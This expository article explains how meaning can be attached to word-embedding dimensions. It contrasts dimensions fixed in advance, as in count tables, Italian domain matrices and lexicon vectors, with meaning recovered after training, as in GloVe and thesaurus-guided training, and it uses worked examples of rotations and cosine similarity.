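# Interpreting Word-Embedding Dimensions: Fixing Their Meaning in Advance or Recovering It After Training

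## What a word-embedding dimension is and why its meaning is in question

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, by recording which words appear near each other, so words with similar surroundings get similar lists. Software that retrieves documents, classifies texts or answers questions uses these lists as input, and social scientists use them as data about language and culture.

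Each position in the list is a dimension. In most trained embeddings, a dimension has no stated meaning. For example, nobody chose what the 57th number in the list for "nurse" should measure. Some researchers decide beforehand what each dimension will stand for, for instance by allowing only words from a dictionary of animals or body parts as dimensions. Others train the embedding without fixing these meanings and then look for meaning in the result, by predicting human-rated properties from the vectors or by finding names for the axes. Both groups call their results interpretable, though they do not always mean the same thing by it.

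### A table whose columns have names

The simplest embedding is a table of counts. Suppose someone counts how often three words in a small corpus appear within a few words of "feather", "pond" and "kitchen". The counts here are fictional.

| | feather | pond | kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| swan | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each row is a word vector, and each column is a dimension with a known meaning. The third column counts how often each word appeared near "kitchen". "Duck" has a 3 there because it appeared near "kitchen" three times, and a reader can check the count by looking up the three passages.

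The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of u · u. For "duck" and "swan" the dot product is 6×3 + 6×4 + 3×0 = 42 and the lengths are 9 and 5, so the cosine is 42/45, or 0.93. The cosine is 15/45, or 0.33, for "duck" and "spoon", and zero for "swan" and "spoon". Doubling every count in a row leaves its cosines unchanged, which is useful because common words have larger counts than rare ones.

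Real tables of this kind are hard to use in practice. The Hyperspace Analogue to Language, a 1996 system, had a row and a column for every word. Its main weakness, according to *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), is that very frequent words such as "the" and "and" dominate the similarities while conveying little about meaning. A table for a vocabulary of 400,000 words would also have 160 billion cells, and in the tables that *GloVe* discusses, 75 to 95% of the cells are zero.

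### Compressing the table

Dense embeddings replace the long rows with short ones, typically of a few hundred numbers. GloVe, short for Global Vectors, is the method that Pennington and colleagues proposed, and it fits the short vectors directly to the table of counts. Training looks for the values that minimise

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + sⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Xᵢⱼ is the co-occurrence count of word i with context word j. Each time two words appear d places apart, GloVe adds 1/d to their count. The vector wᵢ represents word i, and cⱼ is a separate vector for word j in its role as context. The biases bᵢ and sⱼ are single numbers that account for some words being common everywhere. The function f weights each cell by (x/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and by 1 for larger counts. Because f(0) = 0, empty cells drop out. With the fictional counts above, training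 would push the expression for "duck" and "pond" towards log 6, about 1.79, with a weight of only 0.12, since a count of 6 is weak evidence. After training, Pennington and colleagues add each word's two vectors and publish the sum.

*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, a 2024 comparative study, cites evidence that the trained biases closely follow the logarithms of the words' total counts. When the biases account for overall frequency, the dot product approximates how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. It cannot match this exactly because the table of logarithms generally has too much independent variation for short vectors to reproduce (Freyaldenhoven, 2026, *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*).

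The compression reduces each word's vector from 400,000 numbers to 300, and the shorter vectors perform well. Trained on 42 billion words of web text, GloVe correctly answered 75% of a set of analogy questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?". The logarithm and the weighting evidently matter a great deal, as well as the shorter length. On a smaller corpus, a standard matrix method that compressed raw counts to 300 numbers per word scored 7.3%, while GloVe scored 71.7%. Large language models have since outperformed such vectors on most tasks, but Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new ones on recent text, arguing that they remain useful where computing power or data are scarce and where interpretability is the aim.

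A word embedding such as GloVe has no column headings to identify its dimensions. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, give an example from their own GloVe embedding. Words for jobs average 0.38 on its 221st dimension, where the whole vocabulary averages 0.37. On the 57th dimension, they average 0.44 and the vocabulary averages −0.05. The two averages for job words are similar, but only the 57th dimension distinguishes those words from the vocabulary as a whole, and a reader can't tell this from the dimensions' names because they have none.

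### Why the objective does not fix the axes

Someone might supply the missing headings later. That presupposes a definite set of axes to label, and the objective does not determine one.

Take any invertible matrix A, that is, any linear change of the space that another matrix can undo. Multiply every word vector by A and every context vector by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. Each dot product then becomes

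(Aw) · (A⁻ᵀc) = wᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀc = wᵀc = w · c

J depends on the vectors only through these dot products, which A leaves unchanged, and the biases, weights and counts do not involve A, so J has the same value as before. If one set of vectors is optimal, so is every set that some A produces from it. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) make this argument in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* for GloVe, for word2vec, which learns by predicting neighbouring words, and for an older method that factorises a table of words and documents. With 300 dimensions, A has 90,000 entries that the corpus does not determine.

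Recent papers extend the result to new settings. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) derives it for a probabilistic version of word2vec. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves a version for learned vectors that represent categories in a prediction model, and concludes that interpretation should not rest on specific coordinate values.

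A two-dimensional example shows how this freedom can affect a reader's guesses about what the dimensions mean. The vectors in the first column below are again fictional. The second column shows them rotated by the matrix whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the word and context vectors rotate together. In the third column, the first coordinate is multiplied by three for words and divided by three for the context word.

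| | Original | Rotated | First axis tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (6, 1) |
| swan | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| spoon | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (6, −1) |
| pond, as context | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) | (⅓, 3) |
| duck · pond | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| cosine of duck and swan | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| cosine of duck and spoon | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

In the original version, "duck" and "spoon" tie for the highest value on the first axis, and a reader might name the axis "kitchen". The rotated version fits the text equally well, but there "spoon" has the highest value, "duck" is near zero and "swan" is negative, so "utensil" looks like the better name.

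The rotation leaves the cosines unchanged, but the stretch does not. It moves "duck" from being closer to "swan" to being closer to "spoon", although every dot product between a word and a context stays the same. Carrington and colleagues prove that, in general, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosine scores. They also tested a ready-made word2vec embedding on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs with human similarity ratings. They found that its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.700, and that stretching and shrinking its axes by suitable factors raised this to 0.797. They tuned 300 factors on the same 353 pairs that they scored, so the gain would probably not carry over to new pairs, but it does show how far equally optimal solutions can differ on a standard test.

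Researchers can narrow the range of equivalent solutions. A penalty on the length of the vectors rules out stretching, but as Yrjänäinen and colleagues note, it still allows every rotation. Freyaldenhoven similarly finds that if a single set of vectors represents both words and contexts and exactly reproduces a table of co-occurrence ratios, any two solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection, and all distances between words are the same. In *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking*, Bamler and Mandt (2018) observe that an added cost term can break the rotational symmetry too if it treats the axes unequally.

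Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove the freedom altogether. They choose as many context words as there are dimensions and fix the vectors of those words at preset values, which can form any invertible matrix. They prove that the model then fits the text as well as before and that its vectors are uniquely determined. If the preset matrix is the identity, with a 1 in a different position for each chosen word, the k-th coordinate of every word vector is its dot product with the vector of the k-th chosen context word, so it measures the fitted association with that word. Each dimension of a dense embedding can therefore be labeled with a word without worsening the fit. However, converting an embedding to this form usually takes more than a rotation, so its cosine scores may get worse.

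### Whether training favours particular axes anyway

The argument so far concerns the objective. The procedure that minimises it could still single out some axes.

Plain gradient descent does not favor any particular set of axes. It changes each number in proportion to the slope of the loss, and if the starting vectors are rotated, the slopes rotate with them, so the whole run is a rotated copy of the original. Adaptive methods such as Adam and AdaGrad also divide each coordinate's step by a running measure of that coordinate's past slopes. This measure uses squares, and squaring after a rotation gives a different result from rotating after squaring. An online post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates the difference with an experiment in which one rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then undoes the rotation. The resulting model is the same as ordinary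 training would produce with stochastic gradient descent, but not with Adam.

Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe with AdaGrad, and Carlson and colleagues also used it for their new vectors. The question therefore applies to these embeddings, though most of the evidence comes from Adam and from other models. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even small rotations of the data can turn Adam's advantage over gradient descent into a disadvantage on classification problems. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied models that multiply two matrices, as word-embedding models do with word and context vectors. In one experiment, Singh trained pairs of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each pair computed the same function at the start and differed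 only by a rotation of some internal weights. Under Adam, the two diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of those weights, which no rotation can affect, were 56% apart. Under gradient descent, the pairs stayed matched to within rounding error. Singh also proves that any rule which applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, without memory of earlier steps, breaks the symmetry. Singh's tests covered nine optimisers but not AdaGrad, and did not include GloVe, but AdaGrad also scales each coordinate separately.

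Such a dependence can leave visible traces. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined the vectors that pass between the layers of a transformer with 200 million parameters. The coordinates of these vectors are in theory as interchangeable as those of a word embedding, but a few had extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and should be about 3 if the axes are no different from random directions. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell almost exactly to 3 after they applied a random rotation. They ruled out two other explanations and concluded that the Adam optimizer was the most likely cause, but did not claim to have proved it.

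An axis that training singles out may still mean nothing to a person. Şenel and colleagues tested this for GloVe with a list of 110 human-made word categories. For each dimension, they took the words at either end of the ranking and computed what share of a category's words appeared among them. GloVe's dimensions scored close to a baseline of random numbers. Şenel and colleagues also report that a second training run, from a different random start, gave nearly identical results apart from the order of the dimensions. This doesn't show that the axes are stable, because the similarity they describe is in the number of peaks and the total strength of each category, and two unrelated sets of axes could agree on both.

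AdaGrad therefore probably makes GloVe's axes somewhat less arbitrary, in the narrow sense that training from a rotated start leads to a different solution. There is little sign that the axes it favours match human concepts. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly says that words of positive sentiment may lie close together, but that no single dimension is likely to describe positive sentiment.

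### Five things "interpretable" may promise

Comparing dimensions with human concepts requires a record of those concepts. One such record is a thesaurus, which groups words by idea, so a group can stand for a concept. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) uses 300 groups from Roget's Thesaurus, one for each dimension. Feature norms, another such record, are tables of properties that people have listed or rated for words, such as "has wings" for "duck".

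Someone who then calls a dimension interpretable may be promising any of the following.

1. We know how the value came about. The 6 for "duck" under "pond" goes back to six passages. A GloVe coordinate goes back to a documented procedure, but also to a random start and a long series of small adjustments, and no handful of passages accounts for it.
2. The name fits the content. Counts in a column headed "crane" are perfectly traceable, yet they mix birds with building sites, and a reader who thinks only of the bird will misread them.
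3. People can recognise the concept. The word intrusion test checks this by showing people several words that score high on a dimension and one that scores low, and asking them to pick the odd one out. They can succeed without agreeing on a name.
4. The named dimensions together cover the word's meaning. "Feather", "pond" and "kitchen" are each clear enough, but they would hardly separate a spoon from a fork.
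5. A model that uses the vector relies on the dimension as named. A classifier that sorts animals from objects might treat a high "kitchen" value as a sign of an object and so misplace "duck". To find out, someone has to change the value and see what happens to the output.

The values in a count table are traceable by construction, but its dimensions may not be interpretable in other ways. Good results on word intrusion tests are evidence that people can recognise what a dimension means, but not that a classifier uses the dimension as its top words suggest.

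The contrast between fixing meaning in advance and recovering it after training also conflates when someone names a dimension with where its values come from. In a count table, the dimensions are named first and the values are counts. The same is true of a domain matrix, a table whose columns are the words of one controlled dictionary. Training with thesaurus groups also starts from names, but the values are learned. A researcher who labels GloVe's 57th dimension after reading its top words chooses the name once the values have been learned.

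A dimension can also be named first and its values computed from an existing model that was trained without that name. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the direction from "swan" to "spoon" stands for "utensil rather than bird". That direction is (1, −3), and its dot product with "duck" is −1, which is slightly on the swan's side of the midpoint between the two words. After the rotation, the direction is (3, −1) and the value for "duck" is still −1, even though both of its coordinates have changed. If the first axis is tripled instead, "duck" scores 15 and the midpoint scores 12, so "duck" moves to the spoon's side. A dimension defined by words therefore doesn't depend on how the space is rotated, but it still depends on how the axes are stretched.

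## The case for choosing dimensions from a dictionary before counting

A table of counts avoids the problem of arbitrary axes, and each score in it is readable, but a word's row has too many scores to read as a whole. A general table for Italian has about 17,000 columns, one for each frequent word, and "cat" may have a score under thousands of them.

One remedy is to sort the possible columns by subject before counting. Maisto (2024), in *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language*, built 21 domain matrices this way. The matrices all have the same general words as rows, but each takes its columns from a single controlled-domain dictionary, such as a list of foods or vehicles. "Cat" therefore has a row in each matrix, which records its associations with words from that domain.

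### From tagged dictionaries to 21 tables

The noun columns come from an electronic Italian dictionary of more than 129,000 entries, in which linguists have tagged nouns by meaning. The tags mark people, animals, place names and 20 classes of concrete things, such as body parts, furniture and tools. A noun can have several tags. "Scuola" (school) has one for buildings and one for people, because it can also refer to the pupils and staff.

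Maisto required at least 200 words in each list, arguing that a smaller table is so sparse that its similarities become unpredictable. Maisto merged some short lists with related ones: internal organs with body parts, drinks with other liquids, and medicines with drugs. Maisto dropped cosmetics because there was no suitable list to merge it with, and the lists of colours and emotions were also too short. That left 18 noun lists.

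Three further lists contain verbs. Two draw on Lexicon-Grammar, a research tradition founded by the French linguist Maurice Gross that classifies verbs by the sentence patterns they can appear in. They cover psychological verbs such as "to fear" and verbs of location and movement such as "to enter". Maisto compiled the third list, verbs "involving animated bodies", because no existing classification included such a list. It is broader than its name suggests. It includes "to roar" and "to lay (eggs)", but almost half of its entries are verbs of social or physical interaction, such as "to threaten" and "to forgive".

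The rows are the 17,000 most frequent words in Paisà, a corpus of Italian web pages. The smallest table, for money, has 216 columns, and the largest, for nouns that refer to people, has 11,990. Maisto also made a general table with 17,074 columns for comparison. Maisto picked out seven of the domain tables for describing animals and explained what each should capture.

| Table | Column words | What similar rows should reflect |
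|---|---|---|
| Locations | 2,106 | habitat: lions and elephants appear with "savannah" |
| Animals | 2,051 | company: whales and dolphins appear with other sea animals |
| Body parts | 1,206 | anatomy: whales and dolphins appear with "fin" and "tail" |
| Food | 1,148 | diet: giraffes and elephants appear with "grass" and "leaf" |
| Psychological verbs | 630 | feelings an animal has or causes: spiders appear with "fear" |
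| Location and movement verbs | 553 | ways of moving: whales and dolphins appear with "swim" |
| Verbs involving animated bodies | 405 | natural behaviour: eagles and ducks appear with "lay" |

### Scoring by distance in the parsed sentence

The scores depend on grammar. A parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The dog that slept in the old barn barked", "dog" is seven words away from "barked" but only one link away, because "dog" is the subject of "barked". Maisto (2022) introduced this method in *Extract Similarities from Syntactic Contexts* as SD-W2 (Syntactic Distance as Word Window).

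For the Italian tables, Maisto set the window to two, so a pair of words contributes to the score only if they are one or two links apart. The contribution is

M² / d

where d is the number of links and M is a weight for the row word's part of speech. A pair two links apart therefore adds half as much as a pair with a direct link. GloVe also divides by distance, but it measures distance in words. M is large for parts of speech that take part in many links, such as nouns, and small for words such as "the". It depends only on the row word, so it multiplies all the scores in a row alike.

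The 2022 version of the program then corrects for overall frequency. It replaces each total with a measure of how far it exceeds the total expected from the two words' other scores, or with zero if there is no excess. Maisto's worked example is a sentence about President Kennedy's term of office, scored with a wider window and simpler weights. "Until" and "States" are both three links from "Kennedy", and both start with a score of 3. The expected scores, based on the totals for each word, are about 2.3 for "until" and 3.3 for "States", so the correction gives "until" a value of 0.168 and "States" a value of zero. Maisto describes only one change to the program for the Italian tables, and it concerns verbs, so the cells in those tables presumably went through the same correction.

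### Separate columns for subjects and objects

The change was necessary because the distance between two words does not show who did what to whom. In Maisto's example, "rabbits fear foxes", both nouns are one link from the verb. If this sentence were the whole corpus and "fear" the only column, "rabbits" and "foxes" would have identical rows and a cosine of 1, even though only the rabbits are afraid.

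Maisto therefore gave each verb three columns, for its subject, its object and any other role. The sentence now adds to the subject column of "fear" for "rabbit" and to the object column of "fear" for "fox", so the cosine falls to 0. Separate columns for each verb matter because the subject of "to fear" has the feeling, but the subject of "to worry", as in "the exam worried Antonio", causes it. A single subject column for all psychological verbs would have mixed the two roles.

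Maisto compared the similarities of several animal nouns before and after the split. The similarity of "rabbit" to "fox" fell by 4% and to "mouse" by 5.4%, while its similarity to "goat" rose by 7% and to "lizard" by 5%. The drop for "fox" would make sense if the new columns separate hunters from the hunted, but the drop for "mouse" is harder to explain that way, since mice are prey too. Maisto does not compare the changes with human judgements, so they show that the roles affect the scores, but not that the new similarities are better.

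### Reading a description off a row

For example, an invented table of body parts has only three columns and, to keep the arithmetic simple, leaves out the part-of-speech weight and the frequency correction. "The cat's paw" adds 1 to the cell for "cat" and "paw" because the two words have a direct link. "The cat licked its paw" adds ½ because the path between them runs through "licked".

| | fin | paw | wing |
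|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| duck | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The descriptions are easy to read. Writers associate dolphins with fins, cats mainly with paws, and ducks mainly with wings.

The table also shows which words contribute to a similarity. The dot product of "cat" and "duck" is 0×0 + 6×2 + 2×6 = 24, and both rows have length √40, so the cosine is 24/40, or 0.60. Half of this similarity comes from "paw" and half from "wing". A reader can look up the sentences behind the 2 for "cat" under "wing", and might find ones like "The cat seized the duck by the wing". If the 2 for "duck" under "paw" comes from similar scenes, much of the similarity is due to cats hunting ducks and not to any likeness between their bodies.

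A GloVe cosine also breaks down into one product per coordinate, but rotating the axes changes those products without changing the cosine, so the similarity of "cat" and "duck" can't be attributed to any particular coordinate. In the table of body parts it can, and a reader can name the coordinate responsible.

### Why nothing has to be decoded

The psychologist Gregory Murphy asked for something close to this in 2002. He was writing about early embeddings, including latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses a table of words and documents. He granted that they worked well, but objected that they defined words only by their similarity to other words. He wanted to examine the dimensions on which "cat" and "horse" are alike and those on which they differ, and to get the properties of cats and horses from these. He thought an embedding that allowed this could implement theories of concepts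 rather than compete with them.

Most of the researchers Maisto discusses try to meet this demand by decoding. They fit a second model that translates a trained embedding's vectors into features that people have listed or rated. Maisto instead fixes the interpretation "a priori". The choice of dictionary settles the general content of the dimensions before the program processes any text, so nobody has to recover it afterward.

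Choosing dimensions in advance avoids two practical problems with decoders. A decoder must be trained on feature norms, and several researchers Maisto cites complain that these are scarce. A well-known English set, by the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues, covers 541 things. A domain matrix instead needs a word list and a parsed corpus, and Maisto's matrices have 17,000 rows. A decoder can also make mistakes, and it may be hard to tell whether a feature it reports was in the vector or came from the decoder's training. A count table avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second model to interpret it.

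The dictionary makes it easier to interpret similarities between whole rows, though it is unnecessary for single cells, since the general table also has named columns and its scores are just as traceable. In the general table, the similarity between "whale" and "dolphin" adds up contributions from 17,074 columns of every kind, which a reader has to sort before summarising them. In the separate tables, the columns are already sorted, so there is one similarity for anatomy, another for habitat and another for movement. This is roughly the form of answer that Murphy wanted about cats and horses.

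The sorting reflects human choices. The noun tags already existed, but Maisto selected lists to suit the planned experiments and chose the verb classes partly because they would help to classify animal nouns. So although the dimensions are fixed before the counting, they depend on the purpose of the study. A researcher interested in political speeches would need other dictionaries, and might have to write them.

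### Older spaces with readable columns

Researchers had built embeddings with readable columns long before these tables. These earlier embeddings differ mainly in where their values come from. *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2007) proposed using Wikipedia articles as dimensions. Each column is an article, and a word scores highly there if it appears often in that article and appears in few others. Gabrilovich and Markovitch called the method explicit because people had already defined its concepts, unlike the "latent" concepts of LSA.

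Their longer account, *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014), gives the score of word i in article j as

T(i, j) = (1 + log nᵢⱼ) · log(N / dᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in the article, N is the number of articles, and dᵢ is the number of articles that contain the word. If the word does not occur in the article, the score is zero. With natural logarithms, twenty occurrences count about four times as much as one. A further step adjusts for article length. Gabrilovich and Markovitch started from a 2005 copy of Wikipedia with 910,989 articles and removed those that were very short, had few links or described only a date, which left 171,332 columns. They also deleted weak associations. For example, "link" occurred in 106,988 articles, but they kept its scores for only 838.

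The resulting rows are easy to interpret. "Mouse" has high scores under articles about the rodent and articles about computing. To represent a longer text, the method averages the rows of its words. In a sentence about buying a mouse and a screen, both words score high in the computing columns, so those columns have the highest averages.

On the WordSim-353 list of word pairs, the method's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.75, compared with 0.56 for LSA. This was strong evidence at the time that readable dimensions need not perform worse than learned ones. When Gabrilovich and Markovitch used the categories of a web directory as columns instead, the correlation fell to 0.65. They suggest that the directory did worse because its hierarchical categories overlap and the web pages behind them contain a lot of noise. These categories also had clear names, so clear names are not enough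 to show that dimensions fixed in advance were chosen well.

Vectors built from lexicons need no corpus. Faruqui and Dyer (2015), in *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations*, combined several hand-made English resources, including a thesaurus, the lexical database WordNet, and lists in which crowd workers had linked words to emotions and colours. Each of the 172,418 columns is one feature from these resources, and a word has a 1 if the resource assigns it that feature and a 0 otherwise. A word has 34 ones on average. The table below shows part of their example, with the column names written out.

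| | positive | pink | feeling | verb | antonym of "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ugly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Love" and "hate" are both feelings and both verbs, but only "love" is positive and makes people think of pink. Faruqui and Dyer call vectors that record such features "fully interpretable", since every dimension is a linguistic feature.

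This description fits the 1s better than the 0s. The combined vocabulary has 119,257 words, but the emotion lists cover only 6,468 of them. For the other 95% or so, a 0 under "fear" means that nobody rated the word, not that people found it free of fear.

The test results suggest that lexicons and corpora hold different information. Faruqui and Dyer's vectors had a rank correlation of 0.446 with the ratings in WordSim-353, well below GloVe's 0.605. On SimLex-999, whose raters judged similarity rather than mere association, their vectors reached 0.566 and GloVe's 0.369. This is probably because thesauruses record synonyms and categories, while corpora also connect associated words like "tennis" and "racket". When Faruqui and Dyer appended their vectors to those of Skip-Gram, a version of word2vec, the combination beat Skip-Gram alone on all five of their tests.

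The same kind of reader can use all of these tables, but a high value means something different in each.

| | A column stands for | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Maisto's domain matrices | a word from one dictionary, or a verb in one role | the two words often appear close together in parsed sentences |
| Explicit Semantic Analysis | a Wikipedia article | the article uses the word often, and few others do |
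| Lexicon-built vectors | a feature in a lexicon | an editor or crowd worker assigned the feature to the word |

Only the lexicon-built vectors record that somebody judged a word to have a property. In Maisto's method, people choose the columns but the values come from text, so the method can score thousands of words that no one has rated, and in degrees instead of yes or no. But these values are evidence about how people write, and a reader has to infer the words' properties from them.

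### What the construction guarantees

For a domain matrix, the guarantee covers which words the program counted and how. Each column is a word that a linguist listed beforehand. Each score comes from sentences in which the row and column words are at most two links apart, and is adjusted by totals that anyone can recompute. The same corpus, parser, lists and settings always produce the same table, because there is no random starting point. A similarity in the food table can't come from a shared association with vehicles, except through a word that is on both lists. Parsing errors put some scores in the wrong cells, but a reader can find these errors by checking the sentences.

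The column "fin" still does not measure whether something has fins. "Fisherman" and "surfboard" could also score well there. The program also counts spellings rather than senses, so "delfino", which means both "dolphin" and "dauphin", has a single row for both meanings. We cannot tell from the method of construction whether the columns on a list capture what the list's title describes, because that depends on language and the corpus.

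Maisto used the tables to sort animals and vehicles into classes and to infer their features, which helps show whether the tables are useful. Four people named the resulting groups of animals, but Maisto did not test how well people could interpret a column or explain a similarity from its parts. Readers would plausibly do both well, and the invented example above suggests how.

The guarantee also holds only if the original columns are kept. To give the seven tables equal weight when sorting the animals, Maisto compressed each one to 200 columns with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method whose new columns are mixtures of the old. A reader of the resulting vectors still knows which 200 numbers came from the body-part table, but none of those numbers stands for "fin" any more. Faruqui and Dyer used the same method to get vectors of 300 numbers for one of their comparisons,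 and accuracy on a grammatical test fell from 83.3% to 76.2%.

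## The case for tying learned dimensions to concepts during training

Some researchers name the dimensions of short vectors and then change the training so that the learned values fit the names. They claim that a single embedding can then have both readable dimensions and the accuracy of learned vectors.

The most thorough version, mentioned earlier, assigns a thesaurus group, such as GOVERNMENT or FOOD, to each of GloVe's 300 dimensions. Şenel, Utlu and three co-authors describe this method, which they call imparting, in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*. A small extra term in the training objective pushes the words in each group towards high values on the group's dimension. For example, the 32nd dimension stands for JUDGMENT, and its group includes "award" and "review".

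### An extra cost for low values

Imparting keeps GloVe's cost and adds a second part inside the sum:

J′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) [ (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + sⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)² + k (Gᵢ + Hⱼ) ]

Gᵢ adds up g(wᵢₗ) over every dimension l whose group contains word i, where wᵢₗ is the word's value on that dimension. Hⱼ does the same for the context vector of word j. If a word is in no group, its sum is zero. The weight k sets the strength of the new part, and g is the function

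g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) for x below 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

where e is about 2.718. The function always falls as x rises, so training can always lower the cost a little by raising the value. The slope of g determines how hard it pushes. The table gives the push for a word such as "award" on the JUDGMENT dimension, with k at 0.1, the setting that the team chose.

| Value of "award" | g | Upward push (k times the steepness of g) |
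|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.69 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The push is about 80 times as strong at −1 as at 1. It quickly moves a group word out of the negative range, after which the word's value depends mostly on the text.

GloVe's original cost can counteract this push. In a single cell of the table of counts, the slope of this cost is 2 × error × the context word's value on the dimension, where the error is how far the model overshoots the logarithm of the count. If "award" is at 0 and the context word is at 0.5, the two forces balance when the error is 0.1, which means overshooting the count by about 10%. Once "award" has reached 1, an overshoot of about 1% is enough to stop it from rising further. The weight f(Xᵢⱼ) multiplies both parts of the cost, so it doesn't affect this balance.

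The team chose the shape of g partly by trial and error. A function such as 1/x would not work because it would make the loss negative for negative values of x. With e^(−x), which falls more slowly than the chosen function, GloVe did not converge properly, and functions that fell too fast made the new term ineffective. The team also varied k from 0.02 to 0.4. Dimensions matched human categories better as k rose, but the gains were small above 0.1 and stopped at about 0.3, by which point the group words had reached the top of their dimensions. Higher k also lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies.

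### Why the push selects one set of axes

Unlike GloVe's loss, the new term depends on individual coordinates, so its value can change when the vectors are rotated. In the earlier example with fictional vectors for "duck", "swan" and "spoon", the first axis can stand for BIRDS, with "duck" and "swan" as its group. The second column below shows the same rotation as before, and the third shows the rotation that minimizes the new term.

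| | Original | Earlier rotation | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (2.12, −0.71) |
| swan | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| spoon | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (0.71, −2.12) |
| g for "duck" plus g for "swan" | 0.14 | 3.92 | 0.09 |

All three fit the text equally well, but only the best rotation puts both birds well above "spoon" on the first axis, so BIRDS is a suitable name for that axis.

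The new part also discourages stretching because it includes the context vectors, which shrink along an axis when the word vectors stretch. Suppose "duck" and "swan" have context vectors equal to their original word vectors. Tripling the word vectors along the first axis then raises the total from 0.28 to 0.44, because the context vectors' share rises by more than the word vectors' share falls.

### Cutting the thesaurus into 300 groups

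Roget's Thesaurus is organized as a tree that divides into classes, then sections, sometimes subsections, and finally categories, which hold the words. The categories are too numerous and uneven to use directly, so the team wrote an algorithm that cuts the tree at different depths.

They first removed phrases and obscure words. The algorithm then starts at the root and works down level by level, counting the different words below each node.

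1. If a node has at most 452 words, all of them become one group.
2. If it has more and it has branches, the algorithm discards the node and examines each branch.
3. If it has more but no branches, the 452 most frequent words become the group.

For example, a section with 900 words might have branches of 600, 200 and 100. The two smaller branches become groups, and the algorithm divides the largest further. A group may therefore cover anything from a single category to a whole section of the thesaurus.

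The team chose the limit of 452 by experiment, as a compromise. A much higher limit gives a few large groups that share many words, and a much lower one gives many groups too small to represent a concept. At 452, the algorithm produced 566 groups. The team dropped the 259 groups with fewer than 38 words each, then seven more whose words were typically rare, which left one group for each of the 300 dimensions.

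The length of the vectors thus sets the number of concepts, and the size limit partly determines which concepts are used. The thesaurus also groups words by sense, so many words belong to several groups. "Race" is in both BUSINESS and CONDUCT, and training pushes its values up on both dimensions.

### How words outside the groups follow

The team trained on about 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 287,847 words. Only 16,242 of these words belong to any group, and each belongs to about two on average. The new training term therefore acts directly on only 33,319 of the roughly 90 million values in the word vectors, or less than 0.05%.

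GloVe's original cost also changes the vectors of words outside the JUDGMENT group. "Committee" is not in the group, but its value on the 32nd dimension rose, as did those of "academy" and "article". Suppose "committee" often appears near "award" and the model underestimates how often. Gradient descent corrects this by adding a small multiple of the context vector of "award" to the vector of "committee". If the new cost has already raised that context vector's value to 2 on the JUDGMENT dimension, and its value on another dimension is only 0.2, the correction is ten times as large on JUDGMENT. Repeated over many pairs of words, such corrections raise the JUDGMENT values of related words.

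The effect can supply words that the thesaurus surprisingly omits. The group for WARFARE lacks "army", "soldiers" and "troops", yet all three got high values on its dimension, along with "insurgency" and "guerrilla". This is an advantage over vectors built only from lexicons. But any frequent co-occurrence can have this effect, so an ambiguous group word can also give unrelated words high values.

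### Why names and accuracy may be compatible

The team explains that the thesaurus words cover most of the language, and GloVe places the remaining words around them as it normally would. They argue that because the new training term directly affects so few values, it can make the dimensions readable without destroying the structure that GloVe learns. In their tests, the changed embedding did about as well as ordinary GloVe on word similarity and analogies.

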